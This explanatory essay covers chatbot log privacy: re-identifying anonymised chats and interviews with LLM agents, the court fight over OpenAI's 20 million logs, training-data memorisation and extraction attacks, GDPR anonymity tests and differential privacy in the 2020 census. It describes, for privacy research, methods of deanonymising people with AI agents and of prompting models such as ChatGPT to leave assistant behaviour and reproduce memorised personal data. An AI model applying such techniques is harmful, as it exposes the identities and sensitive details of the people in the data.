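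In December 2017 the researchers reported that patients were also exposed, without any decryption. A year of birth and the rough dates of a few operations or childbirths, which someone might learn from a newspaper or a friend, could match a single record. The researchers found unique matches for seven prominent Australians, including current or former members of parliament. The file contained no names to confirm the matches, and because it covered only a tenth of the population, a uniquely matching record could still belong to someone else with a similar history.

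Both releases kept one person's records together under a single number. Lermen and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker. They divided the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets by forum, then had language models try to match each user's comments across the sets. With the attack set so that nine in ten of its matches were right, it matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A company that trains on each chat separately, with no link to the user's other chats, therefore avoids AOL's worst error, but this does not protect the organist, who identified himself in one message.

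### What people put in their chats

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from users who agreed to share their chats in return for free access. Its compilers ran Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for removing personal data, over the text. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) then tested 5,000 of the cleaned English conversations, each from a different internet address, with a commercial Microsoft detector. The detector flagged possible personal data in more than 70 per cent of them, mostly names of people and organisations.

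This is not a count of identifiable people, because some of the names belonged to fictional characters and the detector mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses. The strings it labelled as bank account numbers were all something else, mostly access keys for online services, which are also secret. The sample did contain a real passport number.

More worryingly, almost 15 per cent of the conversations touched on sensitive subjects outside the detector's categories, such as sexual preferences or drug use. GPT-4 sorted the conversations by subject, and its labels were right in 87 per cent of hand checks. WildChat's users may not be typical, since a free service that records everything could attract people with requests other services refuse.

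In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a more ordinary sample. They paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, and found personal information in 34.5 per cent of 1.24 million messages. They then removed the messages in which people stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, and used Llama 3.3, a freely available model, to infer the traits of 1,057 users from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

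The score for country is the least reliable, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names. The model relied heavily on stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and so classified half the women as men. It placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age group. Knowing that someone is probably a Brazilian man does not identify them, but it shortens the list of candidates. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had reported in 2023 that when GPT-4 guessed traits such as home town, occupation and income from people's Reddit comments, its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. They checked the guesses against labels from human readers of the same comments, because they had no official record of the true answers.

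### From traits to names

To name someone, an attacker must also find a public record that fits the traits. Lermen and colleagues tested this on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, handles and other direct identifiers, had a model summarise what each user had written, and gave the summary to an agent, a model that can search the web on its own. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

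Anthropic provided a more realistic target in December 2025, when it published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. A model found 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an agent searched for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li compared the seven strongest candidates with the transcripts and rejected one, leaving six. A match identifies a publication, which may have several authors, but some of the matches were theses with only one.

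Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been warned to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described its redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li points out that the script for another group of interviews included an assurance that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

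Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a name only if it appeared in at least three of four separate runs, twice with high confidence. This removes lucky guesses but not errors the model repeats. To get a test with known answers, they also had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. In a much smaller test, the closest to ordinary chatbot use, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from their own group (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*).

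| Study | Text | Correctly named | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Cleaned profiles of 338 Hacker News users | 226 (25 others named wrongly) | Users' own LinkedIn links |
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists, out of 125 | 6, by publication | Comparison by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews from the same 125 | 9 (2 others named wrongly) | Comparison by hand, with some doubt |
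| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | 43 that passed the repeat test | Agreement between runs; true names unknown |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews about real people | 47 to 48 per cent for the five best set-ups | True names known |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 chats from a group of at most 12 people | 1 person | Group membership |

The highest identification rates come from the people who were easiest to find. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and the Reddit users in Wen and Li's test included many journalists, filmmakers and company founders. Even within that group, the rates varied widely by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the models named about half of the professors on average, but only 6 per cent of the actors. Professors publish under their own names on narrow subjects, while dozens of actors share each film's credits.

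Wrong identifications also do harm. When an agent had the right name in its search results but did not choose it, it named a specific wrong person 82 per cent of the time. If the chat were about an illness, that mistake would link the diagnosis to a stranger.

Wen and Li also tested how much cleaning helps on 143 of the artificial interviews, all ones where at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified the person. Before cleaning, the set-ups identified the right person 75.1 per cent of the time on average. Masking names and places with Presidio lowered this only to 62.0 per cent, and at least one set-up still succeeded on 85.3 per cent of the interviews. The tool had little to mask because the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned alongside a project and a span of years.

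Two stronger treatments cut the average by about half. One used a small model, trained on successful attacks, to find and delete passages that reveal people's identities, which brought the average down to 35.1 per cent. The other replaced identifying facts with false ones, which brought it down to 34.2 per cent. Some attacking models detected that the false facts contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcription errors. The false facts stopped all the attacking models on only 44 of the 143 interviews.

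### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

OpenAI's de-identification of user conversations has been disputed in court, where OpenAI itself argued that it was not enough. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers later joined. They wanted ChatGPT logs to find out whether, and how often, the chatbot's replies reproduced their journalism. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази* (Sizov, 2026), they first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million.

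OpenAI says it removed personal identifiers and other private information, such as passwords, from the whole sample. It then offered to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, calls these "cherry-picked". They would have shown the publishers examples of copying, but the publishers could not have calculated how common it was without the other conversations.

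OpenAI argued that releasing the rest would compromise users' confidentiality, even after de-identification and under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang disagreed, and on November 7, 2025 ordered the company to produce all 20 million. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary that attacks the ruling for trusting anonymisation, quotes her finding that OpenAI failed to explain why the protective order and the company's "exhaustive de-identification" did not adequately protect users. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, Wang also asked why OpenAI had paid to de-identify the entire sample if it never meant to produce it.

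She refused to reconsider in December. On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and found that she had properly weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). According to Sizov, they allege that OpenAI redacted the sample so heavily that the court called it unusable, and that the company already had about 78 million de-identified conversations, which it used internally to look for copied material. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on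 the sanctions request. In November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle much of the case without a trial.

Even if the publishers are right that the process deleted too much for their purposes, it could still have left in clues like the organist's two churches. Wang called the process exhaustive, but she was describing OpenAI's effort, and nobody outside the case can check what the process missed. Her reasoning, like the Five Safes, relied on both de-identification and limits on who could read the logs. That combination is a reasonable way to protect logs in a lawyer's office, but it does not justify publishing them.

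### The case for de-identified chats

A company could fairly reply that most chats hold little that identifies anyone. Many are requests to fix a formula or shorten an email, and even among Anthropic's interviews, which open by asking about the person's work, Wen and Li's repeat test accepted names for only 43 of the 1,250, or 3.4 per cent. Some of the 43 may be wrong. The search may also have missed people, because Wen and Li used a small model for most of it, and larger models did much better on their artificial interviews. Nobody has measured the rate for ordinary chats whose writers are known, and Ko and colleagues' 30 conversations are too few to estimate it. Even if it were a tenth of the rate for interviews, a set of 20 million conversations would contain about 68,000 that someone could trace. As with the census, a low average can hide near-certain exposure for a small group of unusual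 people.

Attackers also need outside information. Most people have no public profile detailed enough to match, and an attacker can't tell in advance who does. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision, the share of named people whom the attack names correctly:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of users who have a public profile to find. The attack names a share T of those users correctly and a share M wrongly. It also names a share F of everyone else, always wrongly. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 chatbot users have such a profile, and T is 40 per cent, M 5 per cent and F 1 per cent. The attack then names 40 people correctly and 104 wrongly, so its precision is only 28 per cent.

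Attackers can improve on this by acting only on the strongest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a cautious attack could still find 9 per cent of those who did, with nine in ten of its answers right. That estimate is shaky because it depends on the attack wrongly naming no more than about one in a million of the people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people.

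All these experiments involve strangers searching the web, so they provide little evidence about whether someone who already knows the user would recognise them. One of the organist's pupils, for example, would recognise him without searching.

Attacks used to be expensive, which helped keep people anonymous. European data protection law treats information as anonymous if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Hours of skilled detective work on each chat might not have counted as such means, but an attempt that costs a dollar or two is harder to rule out. Text that passed the test a few years ago can therefore fail it today. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

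The strongest point in the companies' favour is that they do not publish their training sets. AOL and the Australian health department put their files online, where anyone could spend as long as they liked trying to identify people in them. Far fewer people read a company's stored chats, and removing names makes a casual reader much less likely to recognise someone.

But people other than the company's own engineers may also read the conversations. Christakis found that all five of the chatbot services he compared reserve the right to have people read conversations, that only Gemini's interface warns users about this, and that users usually cannot find out which outside firms have access. The copyright case also shows that a court can order a company to give millions of chats to its opponents, whatever the company promised its users. And if a company trains a public chatbot on its chats,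 strangers can use that chatbot, so whether the training set stays private depends on how much of its text the model can repeat.

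## Does a trained model disclose the conversations it learned from?

A trained model resembles a table of totals more than a file of records, because many millions of texts have shaped the same parameters. The quantity of text used in the first stage of training, called pre-training, supports this view. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. Its pre-training text takes up 22.4 terabytes, while the 13-billion-parameter version of the model takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the model can hold only a small fraction of that text word for word.

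The calculation gives a different result for post-training, where a company would naturally use conversations. The examples OLMo 2 was trained to imitate at that stage total about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly five gigabytes. This is smaller than the model, so the model has room to store them. A model can therefore be like a table for most of its training text and like a file of records for the passages it has memorised.

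### Why a model memorises some passages

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage, exactly or nearly, only because it trained on it. This happens because training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. If the model already gives "families" a probability of 90 per cent after "ovarian cancer can run in", the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. But if it gives "Pruitt" a probability of one in 50,000 after "my sister, Joan", the penalty is −ln(1/50,000), or about 10.8. The model can't learn this surname from any other text, so it can reduce the penalty only by storing something about this conversation. A single pass over the conversation may change the parameters too little to do that, and training on later text can undo the change.

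Models are much more likely to memorise repeated text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported in 2022 that language models generated a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Removing duplicates helps, but the software may miss repeated information that is worded differently. If a user mentions his address and his divorce in 40 chats, in different words each time, the model may still have 40 chances to learn those details.

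CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, lists warning signs that a model may have memorised personal data, including duplicates, rare records, many parameters for the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text). A rare record is one that the model cannot predict from its other data. The CNIL gives the example of a program that learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the program may be much more confident about those homes than about others with the same appliance. Someone could use the difference to work out which homes supplied the data.

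### Extraction, membership inference and their error rates

Researchers measure memorisation by attacking the model. In an extraction attack, they try to make it write out its training text, sometimes by supplying the opening words of a passage. If the model produces the passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, a tester who tries 100 times will almost certainly see nothing, while a stranger who tries 230,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

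The strongest membership inference attacks train many extra models, some with the text in question and some without, and record how well each one predicts it. They then compare the target model's loss (its total penalty on the text) with both groups:

score = Pr(this loss | text in training) / Pr(this loss | text not in training)

A score of 1 gives the attacker no information, and a score of 10 means the observed loss is ten times as likely if the model trained on the text as if it did not.

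Knowing that a chat was in a general chatbot's training set usually reveals little to someone who already has the chat. It would reveal more if the company had trained the model only on messages to a cancer helpline, just as a genome's presence in a patient group revealed that the person had the disease. An attacker who knew most of a message could also test several possible endings, such as different diagnoses, and see which one scores highest.

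Researchers usually summarise such an attack by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen text from the training set higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. This average can mislead when few people are affected. Suppose an attacker tests ten million texts, of which 1,000 were in the training set, and the attack catches half of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would correctly flag 500 texts and wrongly flag roughly 100,000. Researchers therefore also report how many training texts an attack catches when it raises very few false alarms.

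### Experiments on web text

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), on OpenAI's GPT-2. They had the model write a very large number of passages, selected 1,800 that seemed likely to be memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 came from the training data. Of those 604, 78 contained individuals' names or contact details. Some of the recovered text appeared in only one training document.

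Companies then began training their models to act as helpful assistants, and the assistants seldom recited training text in ordinary use. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that the models had still memorized some of it. An odd kind of request made ChatGPT stop acting as an assistant, and the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees. Some contained real people's contact details. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers checked the passages against a huge collection of web text they had assembled.

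Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then obtained pieces of New York Times articles from it. The articles came from the model's earlier training, not from the text used for fine-tuning. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) makes the same point about private data, which may still be in the model even if direct attempts to recover it mostly fail.

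These attacks show what a determined person can get out of a model, but not how exposed an ordinary passage is. Newspaper articles are among the easiest texts to memorise because they often appear on many websites. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) instead studied a random sample of web text. They trained more than 4,000 models with GPT-2's design to run the strongest kind of membership attack.

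| Model size (parameters) | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass, with data in proportion to model size | 0.699 |
| 302 million | One pass, with data in proportion to model size | 0.689 |
| 1,018 million | One pass, with data in proportion to model size | 0.553 |
| 44 million | One pass over the full dataset | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Two passes over half the dataset | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten passes over the full dataset | 0.797 |

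Under normal conditions, where a model sees each text once and larger models get more data, the attack's score never reached 0.7. Training on the same text more than once raised the risk. Larger models were more exposed when the amount of data stayed fixed, but not consistently so when it grew with model size. Longer texts, texts with unusual words and texts seen late in training were easier to detect. Conversations used in post-training may therefore be easier to detect, because post-training comes last.

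Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training set. Of these, 713 had been in it. Random picks would have found about 500, because half of all the texts they tested had been in the training set. For these top-rated texts, the attack multiplied the odds of membership by 713/287, or about 2.5. An attacker who initially gave a particular text a one in 1,000 chance of membership would raise that to about one in 400 if the attack rated it this highly.

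Recovering a text was also much harder than detecting it. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 texts and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50. Even for the text easiest to recover, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. The largest model had about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the result does not carry over directly to today's chatbots.

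### Experiments on conversations and post-training data

Barbero and colleagues had OLMo 2 write a million texts of the kind a user might type, and compared each one with the examples the model had imitated in post-training. Many were near-copies, and some were word for word. The usual software, which compares strings of characters, missed most of them. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice question with the same sum and the same answer but different wrong options. String comparison scored this match 0.70, well below the 0.9 usually needed to count as memorised, while a comparison based on meaning scored it 0.986. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string comparison undercounts memorised text at least tenfold.

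A comparison based on meaning can miss privacy disclosures and can also flag harmless text. It would correctly flag a paraphrase that kept Joan Pruitt's name and her operation, but it might also flag a conversation that kept everything except her name, which would expose nobody. A company testing its own model would need to count the personal facts that remain in the output, which neither kind of score does.

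Barbero and colleagues also studied a model that had learned from maths questions by reinforcement learning, which does not reward a model for repeating its prompts. The model still wrote out some of the questions word for word. They compared it with the same model before this training, the control that the Census Bureau's critics had asked for. The probability of the model producing some questions had risen from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000, and they could not explain why. Maths questions are very different from medical confessions, but a company should not assume that conversations used only as prompts leave no trace in the model.

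Training on ratings seems to be safer than training by imitation if the developer uses a reward model. In 2024, Aneesh Pappu and colleagues reported, from experiments on code-completion models, that a finished model was much less likely to memorise text used to train a reward model, or used in the reinforcement learning that followed, than text it had imitated directly. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot itself to prefer the better-rated reply, which Pappu and colleagues found made the model more likely to repeat the text. OLMo 2's developers used about 378,000 examples this way. A user who clicks a thumbs up can't tell which method the company will use.

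The clearest test on conversations comes from *Hubble* (2025), which planted chats from Personachat in the training data of models built for studying memorisation. Personachat is a research collection in which paid participants play assigned characters. The models memorised the chats, but when given a participant's username and ten possible characters, they could not reliably choose the right one. The more strongly a model had memorised a chat, the less probability it gave to the correct character description.

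So a model that has stored the BRCA1 conversation might be unable to answer a direct question about the woman who wrote it. This protects her only if nobody gets the model to reproduce the conversation. A stranger who had the text could work out who she is without using the first model, by applying the methods used to identify Anthropic's interviewees.

None of this measures what a commercial chatbot reveals of its own users' conversations. There appears to be no public experiment on a company's real chat data. Outsiders cannot easily run one because they would need the original chats to check whether a recovered passage was genuine. Barbero and colleagues could do their study only because the models' developers had published the training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could test their own models against their own logs and publish the disclosure rates without publishing any chats. Until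 one of them does, outsiders have to estimate the risk from web text, planted chats and maths questions.

### What a company cannot check

The Census Bureau could have tested its 2010 tables in combination before releasing them, because it had chosen every number in them. A chatbot's users choose their own questions, so Dinur and Nissim's theorem fits the company's situation more closely than it fit the bureau's.

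A company also cannot list every answer its model might give, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Its testers can only take samples. If they ask a million questions and find no leak, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true leak rate is below about three in a million. A service that writes a billion replies could still leak up to about 3,000 times. This estimate also assumes that users ask the same sort of questions as the testers, and attackers do not. Staff at secure research centres have the same problem when a researcher wants to take a trained model out of the centre.

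Refusal training and output filtering reduce these leaks, but the stored text stays in the model. A filter that blocks exact copies of training text misses lightly reworded versions. Refusal training affects how the model behaves in normal use, and the attacks on ChatGPT worked by disrupting that behaviour.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can still limit how many questions each account asks, watch for suspicious patterns, or replace the model after someone reports a problem. Its position resembles that of an agency that answers researchers' queries on its own computers. If the company instead publishes the parameters, as Meta has done with its Llama models, anyone can download them, remove the filters, fine-tune them and ask unlimited questions in private. The company cannot recall those copies, just as AOL could not recall its search logs. Nor can it update their protections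 against attacks developed years later.

Publishing several versions of a model also allows a kind of subtraction, as overlapping census tables do. Someone with the versions from before and after training on new chats can compare how likely each is to produce a given sentence, as Barbero and colleagues did with the maths questions.

### Reasons to expect little leakage

Most conversations are probably at little risk of disclosure. A typical chat enters the training data once, if at all, among billions of other texts, and makes a request that many other people have made. In the most careful experiment on texts of this kind, Hayes and colleagues could barely tell which ones the model had seen and recovered none with any realistic effort. Companies' filters also remove some of what an attacker would look for.

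Commercial chatbots are harder to attack than open models. Barbero and colleagues' method requires the user to control how the conversation is formatted, which companies normally prevent. Barbero and colleagues think there may be a way around this restriction but did not test one. OpenAI can also block an attack as soon as it learns of it.

An attacker also has to know whether to believe the reply. Language models generate plausible but false names and illnesses, so a stranger told that a Joan Pruitt had surgery for ovarian cancer cannot easily tell whether the model memorized this or made it up. In some census blocks, only one set of records fitted the tables, so an attacker could be sure of the match. A model's replies offer no equivalent check, but an attacker can ask many times and see which details recur, or search the web for Joan.

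These arguments are strong for the average user but apply less well to unusual ones. Someone who pastes the same CV or letter to a landlord into dozens of chats creates the repetition that makes memorisation likely, and someone with a rare disease gives the model text that the rest of its training data doesn't help predict. A company that samples its most useful conversations for post-training may also train on them several times, and the Hayes experiment suggests that each pass adds to the risk.

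### When European law treats a model as anonymous

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. If a model trained on personal data is itself personal data, a company needs a lawful basis for using it and must tell people about it, keep it secure and respect their legal rights over their data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, to address whether such models are anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of parameters. It reasoned that information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that someone may be able to extract it.

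Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about any person in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, which depend on cost, time, available technology and what else the attacker may know. Regulators should normally expect to need a thorough assessment before they accept that a model is anonymous.

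An output filter may help against people who try to extract conversations by questioning the model, but it doesn't protect against someone who has the parameters. A company may need to test a model less if only its employees can use it than if it is open to the public. The opinion also calls for documentation, including of the ratio of training data to parameters, citing a talk at a 2024 conference on privacy in statistical databases. By that measure, OLMo 2 would do well on its pre-training text but badly on its post-training examples.

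In practice, statistical agencies apply a standard similar to the EDPB's. Title 13 makes no exception for small risks, but the Census Bureau's usual methods make identification unlikely rather than impossible. The EDPB openly accepts this remaining risk if it is "insignificant". Its standard is stricter than many agencies' practice in one respect, because a low average risk is not enough if one unusual person can be identified. But the EDPB does not say how small a risk must be to count as insignificant, whereas a statistician can look up the minimum cell size.

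The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) bring the test closer to the statisticians' work by treating an AI model as a form of aggregate data and warning that people can sometimes work back from totals to individuals. One example would fit in a statistical agency's handbook. A company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both reports can calculate that the sixth earns €70,000.

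The guidelines also include the comparison that the census researchers reached after years of argument. If an attacker could draw a conclusion about someone from the released product, but not from a version made without that person's records, the product contains information about that person. Retraining a large model without each user's chats in turn would cost far too much, so a company would have to test a sample of users or use a smaller model.

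The guidelines are more favourable to companies in another example, where an attack correctly infers the salary of one employee in a large organisation but the attacker cannot tell which of the results is correct. The EDPB does not count this as identification. A company could use the same reasoning for a model that mixes a few memorised facts with many invented ones. The argument would fail as soon as an attacker found a way to tell them apart, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make such work cheaper. It advises companies to reassess the risk from time to time. A company could act on a reassessment if the model ran on its own servers, but if it had published the parameters, it could only record that the model was no longer anonymous.

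The rules could still change. The guidelines are a draft, open for public comment until October 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The European Commission has also proposed a broader revision of digital law, the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), the proposal would write into the GDPR a definition of personal data that depends on whether a particular organisation can reasonably identify the person. In a joint response (2026), the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this change. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the present definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

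A company may have broken the law by training a model even if the model is anonymous, because the GDPR applies to the chats from the moment the company collects them. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on December 4, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that training on private communications such as emails and direct messages breaches the GDPR whatever the model later reveals, and that several companies had dropped plans to do it. The statement concerns messages that AI agents read in a user's other accounts, so it does not directly cover what the user types to a chatbot.

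Tests give a company only limited evidence that its model is anonymous. The EDPB's opinion accepts a successful test as evidence that the model resists the attacks the company tried, and the CNIL adds that resisting one kind of attack is not evidence of resisting another. The opinion lists differential privacy, whose limit on disclosure holds regardless of which attacks the company tested, among the design choices regulators should look for.

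## What a mathematical privacy guarantee provides, and what it costs

Differential privacy, which Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, holds even against attacks that nobody has tried, because its limit on disclosure depends only on how the agency or company computed the result. The method also reduces accuracy, and the 2020 census and the first privately trained language models give some idea of how much.

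### What epsilon means

Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into something public, such as a table or a model, using some deliberate randomness. Let x be the dataset and x′ the same dataset with one record removed. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. If δ is zero, the presence of one record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. In practice δ is a tiny number, often about one in ten billion, which allows for very rare results that break the limit.

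The simplest way to meet the definition is to add random noise to a count. In the earlier table of BRCA1 carriers, three women in the northern district were 65 or over. Suppose the agency adds a random whole number z to the 3, and the probability of each z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). The chance of publishing a 5 is then proportional to e^(−2ε). If one of the women had not answered, the true count would be 2, and the chance of publishing a 5 would be proportional to e^(−3ε). The first chance is e^ε times the second, which is the most the definition allows. The typical error is about 1/ε, or one person at ε = 1 and ten people at ε = 0.1. An error of ten makes a count of three useless but hardly matters in a count of three million.

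Epsilon also limits how much a suspicion can grow. Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the woman's conversation about her test result is in a chatbot's training data. Nothing the chatbot writes can multiply those odds by more than e^ε (ignoring δ).

| Epsilon | Largest factor | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
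| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

These are ceilings. At ε = 10 the mathematics no longer rules out near-certainty, but a real attacker might still learn nothing.

The guarantee covers only what depends on a person's own record. Abowd and Hawes give the example of a woman who smokes and was born long after a 1954 study of smoking and lung cancer. The study lets anyone infer that she has a higher risk of lung cancer, but it cannot have disclosed her data, because she was not in it.

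### How guarantees add up

Each new release from the same data weakens the protection. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an independent review, gives the basic rule that the epsilons of separate releases add up. If a company made 20 releases from the same chats over the five years for which Anthropic may keep them, each at ε = 1, the total would be 20, a guarantee too weak to rule out much disclosure at all.

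More careful accounting gives a better answer. If the noise follows a bell curve, statisticians can track a different quantity, ρ (rho), which also adds up, and convert the total to epsilon at the end:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, a release at ε = 1 has a ρ of about 0.0106. Twenty such releases have a total ρ of 0.213, which converts to an ε of about 4.6. The stranger's suspicion could then rise from 1 to about 51 per cent.

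Nothing anyone does later with a released result adds to the total privacy loss. People can ask a privately trained model any number of questions without weakening the guarantee, so the company doesn't need to foresee every answer the model might give. But the company uses up more of the privacy budget each time it goes back to the chats, whether to train the next model, build an abuse classifier or publish usage statistics.

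Hotz and colleagues object that privacy budgets force an agency to refuse requests. Jarmin and colleagues reply that any method that protects anyone must also refuse requests, because a product that could answer unlimited questions accurately would be equivalent to the confidential records.

### The 2020 census, step by step

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes the software the Census Bureau built for its main 2020 tables. It works as follows:

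1. For each block, the software counts the people with every combination of characteristics. The redistricting tables, which states use to draw voting districts, have 252 combinations of voting age, race and ethnicity. An average inhabited block had 56 people, so most of these counts are zero.
2. It adds up the blocks to get counts for larger areas, including counties, states and the whole country.
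3. It adds random noise to selected totals at every level.
4. Starting with the country, it looks for whole numbers, none below zero, that fit the noisy totals as closely as possible.
5. It repeats this for the states, whose counts must add up to the national ones, and so on down to the blocks.
6. It turns the finished block counts into artificial records, from which the bureau's usual software makes the tables.

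*Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) gives the amounts of noise for a later, more detailed set of tables. The noise in each count has a variance of 1/ρ. For most totals in the tables about people, the bureau set ρ at 0.0999 for each state and 0.0011 for each block. The typical error before adjustment was therefore about 3 people in a state count and 30 in a block count.

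An error of 30 is large for a block of 56 people, but the adjustment reduces it because the block counts must add up to the more accurate count for the larger area that contains them. If the bureau had used the whole budget on blocks, the typical error in a block count would have been only 1.4 people. But in a state with 100,000 blocks, the typical error in the state total would have been 1.4 × √100,000, or about 450 people. Starting with the largest areas keeps their totals accurate and leaves most of the uncertainty in the smallest areas, where individuals are easiest to identify.

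The bureau published some figures with no noise, including each state's total population and the number of housing units, nursing homes, prisons and similar institutions in each block. The guarantee does not cover what these figures reveal. Cumings-Menon and colleagues point out that if a block has no nursing home, anyone can tell that a particular resident doesn't live in one.

### The rise in epsilon

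In *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), the bureau said it aimed to use the lowest epsilon that would meet users' legitimate needs, and epsilon rose with nearly every version.

| Version | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| 2018 test census in Rhode Island | 0.25 |
| First trial on 2010 data, October 2019 | 6 (4 for people, 2 for housing) |
| Second update, redistricting tables only, September 2020 | 4.5 |
| Third update, April 2021 | 12.2 |
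| Final redistricting tables, June 2021 | 19.61 (17.14 for people, 2.47 for housing) |
| Trial of the detailed tables, March 2022 | 39.91 |
| Final redistricting and detailed tables together, 2023 | 53 |

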